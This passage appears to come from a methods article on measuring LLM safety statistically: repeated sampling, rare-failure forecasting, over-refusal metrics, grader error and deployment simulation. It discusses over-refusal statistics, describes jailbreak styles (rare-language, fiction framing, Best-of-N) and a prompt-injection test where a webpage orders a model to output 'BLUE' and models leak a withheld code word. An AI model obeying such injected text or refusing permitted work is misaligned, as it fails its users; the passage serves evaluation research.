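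An evaluator with results for thousands of prompts can estimate each prompt's failure probability more precisely than this, because the results for the other prompts show which probabilities are common. Of the 4,923 prompts that passed five trials with Qwen, 84% then passed 150 more, so hardly any of them can have a failure probability near 45%.

A few trials per item are also enough to estimate how much the items differ. Let $X_i$ be the number of failures in $k$ trials on item $i$. The product $X_i(X_i-1)$ counts the ordered pairs of different trials that both failed. There are $k(k-1)$ such pairs, and each fails twice with probability $p_i^2$, so

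$$\text{expected value of } \frac{X_i(X_i-1)}{k(k-1)} = p_i^2$$

Averaging this over all items estimates the mean of $p_i^2$. Subtracting the square of the aggregate rate then gives the variance of $p_i$, the part of the total variance that lies between items.

Two trials per item are enough to estimate how much the failure probability varies across items. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 items twice and sees 200 failures, a 10% failure rate. If 50 items fail both times, the mean of $p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the failure probability of item $i$, is about 0.05. The variance is then about $0.05 - 0.01 = 0.04$, so the failure probabilities have a standard deviation of around 20 percentage points.

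But two trials are too few to identify the bad items. Some of the 50 items that failed twice may always fail, while others may fail half the time. Many other items that fail half the time will have passed both trials.

$k$ trials per item allow an unbiased estimate of the any-failure rate for up to $k$ trials, but not for more. An item that fails once in a thousand trials will almost certainly pass five, just like an item that never fails, but it has a 14% chance of failing at least once in 150. Broadwater and Broadwater's short run therefore could not have predicted the 1,554 failing prompts without some assumption about how many prompts had very small failure probabilities.

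On real test items, a model can succeed almost every time or almost never. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 programming tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. Only about a third of the total variance came from differences between attempts at the same task. As a result, the average over 512 runs varied by about 1.0 percentage point between repeats, compared with the 1.75 points expected if every run had the same chance of success.

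### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A popular model receives far more requests than any evaluator can send, so failures that never appear in testing may still appear in use. If a million people each send a request with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response, the average number of unsafe responses is one, and the probability of at least one is 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from a few hundred test queries. They estimated each query's failure probability, even where it was tiny, and studied how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

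Their method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics originally developed for things like record floods. It converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assumes that among the riskiest queries the logarithm of the share with a score above $\psi$ follows a straight line:

$$\log(\text{share of queries above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries fails with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$, $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast is then about 2.7 for 10,000 queries, a failure probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%.

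Jones and colleagues tested 2024 versions of Claude with queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

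To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is only a rough stand-in for harmful answers in general. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt. They also note that they did not test forecasts beyond a thousandfold increase in queries.

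If future queries come from the same distribution and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ queries is exactly $1-(1-\bar p)^N$, so it depends only on the average. But a few rare, risky queries may account for most of that average, and a small test can easily include none of them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, worked on measuring small probabilities for individual prompts. They first used brute force, sending 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each:

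| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B look almost equally safe on one try, but after 10,000 tries Llama has failed on nearly three times as many requests. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the single tries always used the model's most likely next word, while the 10,000 tries used temperature 1. Phi-4 gave no harmful response to 73% of the requests in 10,000 tries each. If the grader is right, its failure probability on each of those requests is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence.

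Angell and colleagues then found a cheaper method. They altered each model's internal activity so that it refused less often, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. If $P(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing response $x$, $Q(x)$ is the unsafe version's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

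Importance sampling draws responses from an unsafe version of the model and counts a harmful response as a thousandth of a failure if that version produces it a thousand times as often as the original. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Around 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators generally can't use it on closed models. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful response that the original could. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn requests and models that don't reason before answering.

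A precise estimate for one wording can still be misleading. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the requests in 25 ordinary, non-adversarial ways. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separately measures stability across repeated runs of the same prompt and stability across irrelevant changes to it. Repeating a prompt, even 10,000 times, measures only stability across runs.

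Angell and colleagues could still use a sample of 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the unseen ones fairly accurately. This was a rather easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the unseen ones were new versions of requests already in the sample.

All these calculations also assume that trials are independent. This is reasonable when each trial starts a new conversation, but people who get a refusal often continue in the same conversation, where the model's earlier replies are part of its input. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that conversation history and the state of the service can make results depend on one another. Repeated requests after a refusal could therefore be more or less likely to succeed than $1-(1-p)^k$ suggests, and an evaluator would have to test whole conversations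 to find out.

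## Refusing too much and refusing too little

Most of the safety tests described so far contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure over-refusal. A test that also includes harmless requests can, but its scoring then has to account for two kinds of mistakes, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

Meteorologists record yes-or-no forecasts in a table with four cells. *Forecast verification* gives this made-up year of daily rain forecasts:

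| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rain | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| Forecast no rain | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The frequency bias is the number of days with a rain forecast divided by the number of days with rain. Here it is 120/105, or 1.14, which looks close to the ideal value of 1. Yet 61 of the 365 forecasts were wrong. Misses and false alarms cancel in this score:

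$$\text{frequency bias} = 1 + \frac{\text{false alarms} - \text{misses}}{\text{days with rain}}$$

The forecaster could even have reached a perfect 1 by missing another 15 rainy days.

The same table works for refusals if harmful requests replace rainy days and refusals replace rain forecasts. A miss is then unsafe compliance, and a false alarm is over-refusal. If 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a model refuses exactly 100, it has refused the right number, but all 100 could be harmless requests.

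### Two models with the same accuracy

Accuracy counts both complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one as mistakes, so it can't show which kind a model makes more often. Suppose a cautious model and a permissive model are both 90% accurate on a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The cautious model could comply with 10 harmful requests and refuse 90 harmless ones, while the permissive model complies with 90 harmful requests and refuses 10 harmless ones.

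Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $H$ the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (the hit rate) and $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses (the false alarm rate). Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

Changing the mix of prompts breaks the tie, in either direction. The table also includes F1, another popular score:

| Share of harmful prompts | Accuracy, cautious | Accuracy, permissive | F1, cautious | F1, permissive |
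|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6% | 96.4% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 83.6% | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Whoever chooses the prompts therefore decides which model comes out ahead, although neither model has changed.

### Balanced accuracy, the Peirce score and F1

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, $(H + 1 - F)/2$. It doesn't depend on the mix of prompts, so both models score 90% in every row of the table. The Peirce skill score, which medical researchers call Youden's J, is $H - F$. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it contains the same information, but a score of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often. The rain forecasts score 0.78 − 0.15 = 0.63.

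Both scores still give the same result to models with opposite faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

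F1 repairs a different problem. A model that never refuses anything is 90% accurate if only 10% of the prompts are harmful, because it gets credit for every harmless request. F1 leaves out the correct negatives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

F1 gives a model that never refuses a score of 0, because the model hasn't refused any harmful prompts. But F1 still depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test, and it weights answering a harmful prompt the same as refusing a harmless one.

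*GuardianBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice hazards in pictures, combines accuracy on unsafe cases, $S$, and accuracy on safe cases, $U$, using their harmonic mean, $2SU/(S+U)$. This heavily penalizes one-sided models, and a model that always gives the same verdict scores 0. But swapping $S$ and $U$ doesn't change the score, so the cautious and permissive models both score 0.89.

### A lower threshold or better discrimination

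The cautious and permissive models could be the same model with a different refusal threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, treats every request as having some amount of apparent danger. The model refuses if this amount is above its threshold. If the apparent danger of harmful requests and that of harmless ones follow two bell curves with equal spread, the hit and false alarm rates are enough to calculate how far apart the curves are ($d'$) and where the threshold lies relative to their midpoint ($c$):

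$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily.

The cautious and permissive models both have a $d'$ of 2.97, with thresholds of −0.57 and +0.57. With a threshold of zero, either would refuse 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, and its balanced accuracy would rise from 90% to 93%. So balanced accuracy and the Peirce score can improve even if a model gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. (Splitting the Brier score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty doesn't separate threshold from discrimination either, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out.)

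Instructions to a model seem to change mainly its threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When the prompts prioritized refusing instead of answering, all 13 models refused more readily, and the average threshold fell from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a typical $d'$ of 2.4, that drop would mean refusing about 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. More explicit instructions also lowered the threshold, from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41).

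The evidence is good for the ten open models, which received 850 requests under each prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30, so their individual results mean little. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, which makes models look more permissive than they are.

Dong and colleagues directly lowered the threshold for acting in several models by altering their internal activity, then trained copies to behave the same way without the alteration. Discrimination did not change significantly, but accuracy rose for models that had acted too rarely and fell for models that had acted too often. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy would have concluded that the same intervention improved some models and damaged others.

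### Tests for both faults

XSTest, released in 2023, was the first test designed to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, the way a question about killing a computer process might, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench found a positive correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models.

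Even XSTest's slightly uneven mix of safe and unsafe prompts can affect how models rank. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the error rates on the two types of prompt, weighting each by its share of the test (250/450 for safe prompts and 200/450 for unsafe ones). A model that refuses everything gets an error rate of 56%, and one that complies with everything gets 44%. The second model scores better only because XSTest has 50 more safe prompts than unsafe ones.

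More safety needn't come with more over-refusal. In an audit of 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found practically no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe compliance (−0.03). These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
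| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama refuses too much and DeepSeek too little, so which one makes fewer mistakes depends on the mix of prompts. At these rates, DeepSeek makes fewer only if less than 27% of the prompts are harmful. Qwen made fewer mistakes of both kinds than Llama, so it would make fewer on any mix. Airavata, a model built for Hindi, often made both kinds.

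These models are now old, and newer ones rarely refuse XSTest prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a set of harmless requests from 2025. (On sets of harmful requests, they refused 59.7% to 98.4%.) An over-refusal rate therefore depends on the choice of harmless prompts as much as a failure rate depends on the choice of harmful ones.

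Weidener and colleagues made the harmless and risky prompts as similar as possible. Each of their 47 sets contains the same kind of protein-design task for three targets: a benign human protein, a protein from a moderately dangerous organism, and a "dual-use" one, such as a toxin. They tested 19 models in May 2026. The Peirce score below compares refusals of the benign and dual-use prompts:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Peirce score |
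|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi refused nearly everything and Llama refused almost nothing, yet their Peirce scores are almost the same. The score correctly shows that neither model distinguished prompts it should refuse from prompts it should answer, but it doesn't show which model would help someone with a toxin.

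Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Opus more than doubled its refusals of benign prompts. The test could not have shown any improvement on dual-use prompts, because version 4.6 already refused all of them. The change looks like a lower threshold for refusing, though it may come from filters in Anthropic's service rather than the model. The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them isn't necessarily right. Grok has the best Peirce score in the study but did not refuse 18% of the dual-use prompts, so a developer worried mainly about biological weapons might reasonably prefer either version of Opus.

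### Pairs that differ in one detail

An evaluator can also write pairs of prompts that differ in one safety-relevant detail and have opposite correct answers, then give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the detail and gives the same answer to both prompts in each pair gets half of the prompts right but earns no credit.

*GuardianBench* has 1,512 pairs of test items. The two items in a pair share a scene, but one has a safe instruction and the other a hazardous one. A model can get both verdicts right, give both items the same verdict, or get both wrong. A model that always ignores the instruction scores 50% accuracy, the same as one that gets both verdicts right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half.

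*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) extends the idea to sets of three prompts, with one benign, one ambiguous and one malicious in intent. Models with similar average safety scores differed substantially in how many sets they handled safely across all three prompts.

The benchmark in Reynolds (2026), *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, tests whether models obey the right text. In one prompt, the user asks for a summary of a webpage that contains a command to ignore the user and output the word BLUE, and the model should summarise the page. In the paired prompt, the user directly asks for BLUE, and the model should output it. Three small models fully completed 36 of 54 individual tasks, but got both answers right in only 12 of 24 pairs.

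Independent answers would have given only about 44%, so this drop from 67% to 50% isn't evidence of inconsistency. The individual pairs are more informative. All three models succeeded on the webpage pair, and all three gave away a code word that a policy in the prompt told them to withhold. This is mainly a demonstration of the method, because there were only 18 prompts and Reynolds wrote and graded them alone. The prompts in each pair also differ in more than one detail, because they require different types of response.

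*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) used stricter pairs to test whether six small open models could judge which operations are safe for particular circuit boards. For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for an Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, but too much for an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010, whose limit is 5.5 volts. Gemma 3 12B labeled the supply safe for both boards, even when its prompt included the limits.

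Gemma was the most accurate of the six models, at 69%. In 15 pairs of cases, the operating value was 5% below the board's limit in one case and 5% above it in the other. Gemma got 19 of these 30 cases right (63%), but got both right in only four pairs. In each of the other 11 pairs, it got exactly one right, as it would by giving the same verdict on both sides of the limit. It did better when only the board changed, getting both right in 11 of 16 pairs.

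Some descriptions left out a fact needed for the decision, so the correct verdict was that there was not enough information. The six models judged only 0% to 19.5% of these cases correctly, compared with 66.4% to 84.1% of clear violations. The higher figures are partly due to the models' low threshold for calling operations unsafe. Llama 3.2 3B recognised 84.1% of violations but only 25.9% of operations well within the limits.

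Giving the models the boards' limits and asking them to reason in steps cut approvals of unsafe operations from 66.3% to 24.7%, but raised rejections of safe ones from 35.4% to 48.2%. The models became more cautious, but also better at telling safe operations from unsafe ones. At first they approved both about equally often, but afterwards they approved roughly half of the safe ones and a quarter of the unsafe ones.

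A model that always refuses and one that always complies both get every pair wrong, so they receive the same pair score. An evaluator still needs the two error rates to see which fault a model has.

### The case for a single score

One can argue that a combined score is unavoidable. A developer choosing between the cautious and the permissive model has to pick one, and any choice implies some view of how bad the two faults are. If an unsafe response costs $C_u$ and an unnecessary refusal costs $C_r$, the average cost per request is

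$$\pi\, C_u (1-H) + (1-\pi)\, C_r F$$

The cautious model's unsafe compliance rate is 16 points lower and its over-refusal rate is 16 points higher, so it is the better choice whenever $C_u/C_r$ is greater than $(1-\pi)/\pi$. If 1% of real requests are harmful, an unsafe response would have to be more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal for the cautious model to be better. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude joke. *Forecast verification* makes a similar point about airports, where missing fog can be so serious that forecasters are justified in predicting it too often.

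This is a good argument for combining the two error rates, but not for hiding the weights. Accuracy treats every error as equally bad, so the weight on each error rate depends on the test's mix of prompts. Balanced accuracy also implies a weighting, though it seems more neutral. If 1% of real requests are harmful, ranking models by balanced accuracy amounts to treating an unsafe response as exactly 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, a ratio that few people who report the metric would have chosen deliberately.

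Reynolds argues that combining results with weights or real-world frequencies requires an explicit decision context and its own evidence. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest writing system prompts that set the refusal threshold according to the relative seriousness of the two faults, which somebody must first estimate. The estimates would probably differ greatly between a hospital and a children's game. The operators of each could work out their own ranking from the two error rates, but not from a combined score alone.

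## When graders err in both directions

If a grader misses some unsafe responses and wrongly flags the same number of safe ones, the failure rate it reports will be correct, no matter how many of its labels are wrong.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the measured rate $m$ is on average

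$$m = \theta\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The missed failures make up $\theta(1-\text{sensitivity})$ of all responses and the false alarms $(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$. These are equal only when the true rate is

$$\theta^* = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{specificity})+(1-\text{sensitivity})}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates any rate below this balance point and understates any rate above it. For a grader with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the balance point is 50%:

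| True failure rate | Missed failures | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 4% | 68% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 4% | 16% | 32% |
| 5% | 1% | 19% | 23% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

In every row, the grader mislabels one response in five. A developer who validated it on a sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses would find that it reported the right failure rate. On a safer model that fails 5% of the time, it would report a failure rate of 23%. Out of 1,000 responses, it would correctly flag 40 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 190 of the 950 safe ones.

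The grader also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate drops only from 26% to 23%. Rare failures are hard to measure accurately even with a good grader. A grader with 80% sensitivity would need 99.8% specificity to measure a true rate of 1% correctly.

### A check of 200 responses

Broadwater and Broadwater, who used GPT-4o mini as the grader in their repeated-sampling runs, compared its labels with a person's. One of them scored 200 responses without seeing the grader's labels. Their published figures imply these counts:

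| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Grader: safe | 23 | 87 | 110 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The two agreed on 80.0% of responses, and Cohen's kappa was 0.598 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the responses the grader flagged, 81.1% were unsafe (its precision), and it flagged 76.0% of all unsafe responses (its sensitivity, or recall). Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of flagged responses to unsafe ones, here 90/96, or 0.94. The grader's failure count was only 6% too low, although one label in five was wrong.

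This near-balance is fragile. In an earlier check, before the human scorer had trained on the scoring rules, precision was 81.7% and recall 69.7%, so the grader's count was about 15% too low.

The result also doesn't carry over to the full runs. The grader flagged 45% of the sample, but only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's in the full runs. The sample must have contained a far higher share of failures than the full runs did, but Broadwater and Broadwater describe it only as 100 responses from each model. The grader flagged 16% of the safe responses in the sample. It can't have flagged safe responses at that rate in the full runs, where it flagged less than half that percentage of all responses.

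Misses are harder to rule out. In the sample, the human judged 21% of the responses that passed to be unsafe. If the same share of passes in Qwen's long run were unsafe, its real failure rate would be about 25%, more than three times the reported figure. That estimate is probably far too high, because the sample seems to have favoured difficult cases, but a substantial error is still possible.

### Ranking models with unreliable labels

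A grader that gets every failure rate wrong may still rank models correctly. The formula for the measured rate can be rearranged as

$$m = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,\theta + (1-\text{specificity})$$

If a grader does better than chance, the factor in front of $\theta$ is positive, so a higher true rate always gives a higher measured rate. With enough responses, even a poor grader would rank all models correctly if its sensitivity and specificity were the same for every model.

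Researchers in machine translation and other kinds of text generation have long distinguished a metric's agreement with human judgment on whole systems from its agreement on single outputs. For grammar correction, *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) found that most of GPT-4's system-level correlations with human judgment were above 0.9. The paper warns that the usual test, with only a dozen systems, may no longer be hard enough to distinguish good metrics from very good ones.

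*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 automatic graders on the responses of 63 models. It compared each grader's ranking of the models with one based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. The best grader reached 0.83. Graders that did better on single responses did not always rank models better.

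Gera and colleagues explain that it matters how a grader's errors are spread across models, as well as how many it makes. Suppose model A fails 5% of the time and model B 8%. A grader catches 80% of the failures of both, but wrongly flags 10% of A's safe responses and only 5% of B's. It would report failure rates of 13.5% for A and 11.0% for B, so B would look safer even though it fails more often. In *JuStRank*, most graders strongly favoured one model, Athene-70B, and often ranked it first. An older version of GPT-4 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the graders was 38th.

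High agreement on rankings can also come mostly from easy comparisons. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) examined a popular automatic evaluation whose ranking of models correlated with the human ranking (tau = 0.87). For pairs of models whose scores were within two points of each other, tau was only 0.20. Developers usually report score improvements of about this size, so the high overall tau is little evidence that the evaluation ranks such close models correctly.

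Newer graders have not solved the problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five of them 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, written by nine models:

| Grader | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau | Model pairs reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
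| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual votes, yet ranked the models almost as the voters did. Part of the disagreement is noise in the votes, because only one user judged each pair of responses, and this noise averages out over many votes. Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did, which is the kind of uneven error that disrupts a ranking. The votes measure preference, not safety, so the graders that matched the voters more closely aren't necessarily more correct.

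Graders can also produce nearly the same ranking but different failure rates. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research agents, used a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model to grade the same 9,874 checklist items. The two agreed on 92.8% of them, but Qwen passed 648 items that DeepSeek failed and failed only 67 that DeepSeek passed. The failure rate was 17.9% with DeepSeek and 12.0% with Qwen, although the two ranked the agents almost identically. A developer choosing the best agent could use either grader, but one who had promised a failure rate below 15% would meet that promise only with Qwen.

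### Audits of attacks and benchmarks

Graders can also agree fairly well on an overall attack success rate while disagreeing about nearly every attack. Nguyen and colleagues used the three graders from their repetition experiment to score eight ways of attacking three models. The average success rate over all the attacks was 20.0% with a classifier trained on human preferences and 26.8% with the language-model grader, but for the typical attack the two graders differed by about 28 percentage points.

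Neither the classifier nor the language model is consistently the stricter grader. The classifier counted 62.7% of attacks in rarely used languages as successful, compared with 2.7% for the language model. When the attack wrapped the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier counted no attempts as successful, while the language model counted 37.3%. The grader that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the rare-language attacks as successful. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses to these attacks and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The full set had no human labels, so the other disagreements can't be settled.

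*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes human labels for 6,642 attack responses that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. Nobody labelled the responses that the grader had passed, so the audit can't show how far missed harmful responses offset these false alarms.

The audit then tested four other safety graders on 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, and they were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. Random guessing would still give about the right failure rate on this set, because half the responses are harmful. The test was unusually difficult because every harmless response in it had already fooled one grader, and typical refusals are much easier to recognise. But attackers who search for responses that a grader will flag also collect difficult cases.

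The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, and a single false alarm from the grader can make the attack on that request count as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. This adjustment removes false alarms but does not add the successes the grader missed, so the adjusted rates may be too low.

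Mistakes in the scoring software can be even larger. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight tests of cybersecurity knowledge and skill with ten models. Changing only the method for extracting answers from stored responses moved one score by 79.7 points, though the median change was 1.3 points. One test stopped each response at the first line break, which for Qwen 3.6 came before the answer. Fixing this and letting the model finish its reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points. After the researchers standardised the scoring and other settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one test.

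These software faults turn good answers into blanks and never the reverse, so they don't cancel out. Someone who reads a few dozen responses will probably notice them. Balanced grading errors are harder to notice because the total looks plausible.

### Correcting the rate

If an evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

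$$\hat\theta = \frac{m-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the grader that reported 23%, this gives $(0.23-0.20)/0.60$, or 5%, the correct rate. For Qwen's 7.5%, using the error rates from the 200-response check, it gives about −15%. This impossible result is another sign that those error rates don't hold for the full run.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate differently. People label some of the responses, and the evaluator adds the average difference between their labels and the grader's:

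$$\hat\theta = m + \text{average of (human label} - \text{grader label)}$$

The human-checked responses must be representative of the test. On the balanced sample, the grader's misses and false alarms offset each other, so the average difference is zero and the correction would leave the incorrect 23% unchanged. On a random sample of the safer model's own responses, the average difference would be about −18 points, and the correction would give the right figure of 5%. Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction when the failure rate may differ between the validation sample and the test, because it requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

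That requirement often fails when evaluators compare models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied two graders on biology questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. For the other, it was 0.18 and 0.53. Using one model's validation data to correct both models' scores could reverse the comparison and produce a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to validate the grader separately on each model.

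The Rogan–Gladen correction is also imprecise when failures are rare. Suppose people label 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses and find that the grader classifies 80% of each group correctly. The estimate of its specificity then has a standard error of 4 points, which the correction increases to about 6 points in the final failure rate. A true rate of 5% could easily be estimated as zero or 15%. If people instead labelled 200 random responses and the evaluator estimated the rate from those labels alone, the standard error would be only 1.5 points.

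Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, at a true rate of 5%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both before this correction outperformed human labels alone. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, mostly avoids this problem by giving less weight to an uninformative grader. In this example, the weight would be about 0.16, and the estimate would be barely more precise than one from human labels alone.

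None of these methods changes any individual label. After correcting 23% to 5%, the evaluator still has 230 flagged responses out of 1,000, of which 40 are unsafe, and another ten unsafe responses among the 770 that passed. A person could find the 40 by reading every flagged response, but would have to read the other 770 to find the remaining ten. Correcting each prompt's failure rate separately would work only if the grader were equally accurate on every prompt, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varied considerably from one harmful request to another.

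## Forecasting misbehaviour before release

A corrected failure rate still describes only the prompts in a test. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how often it will misbehave with real users. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for forecasting this, called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations between people and an earlier model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves.

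### Replaying old conversations

The method starts with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removes identifying information, picks user messages at random, and deletes everything after each chosen message. The new model then replies. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks them for known kinds. The share of replies the grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies.

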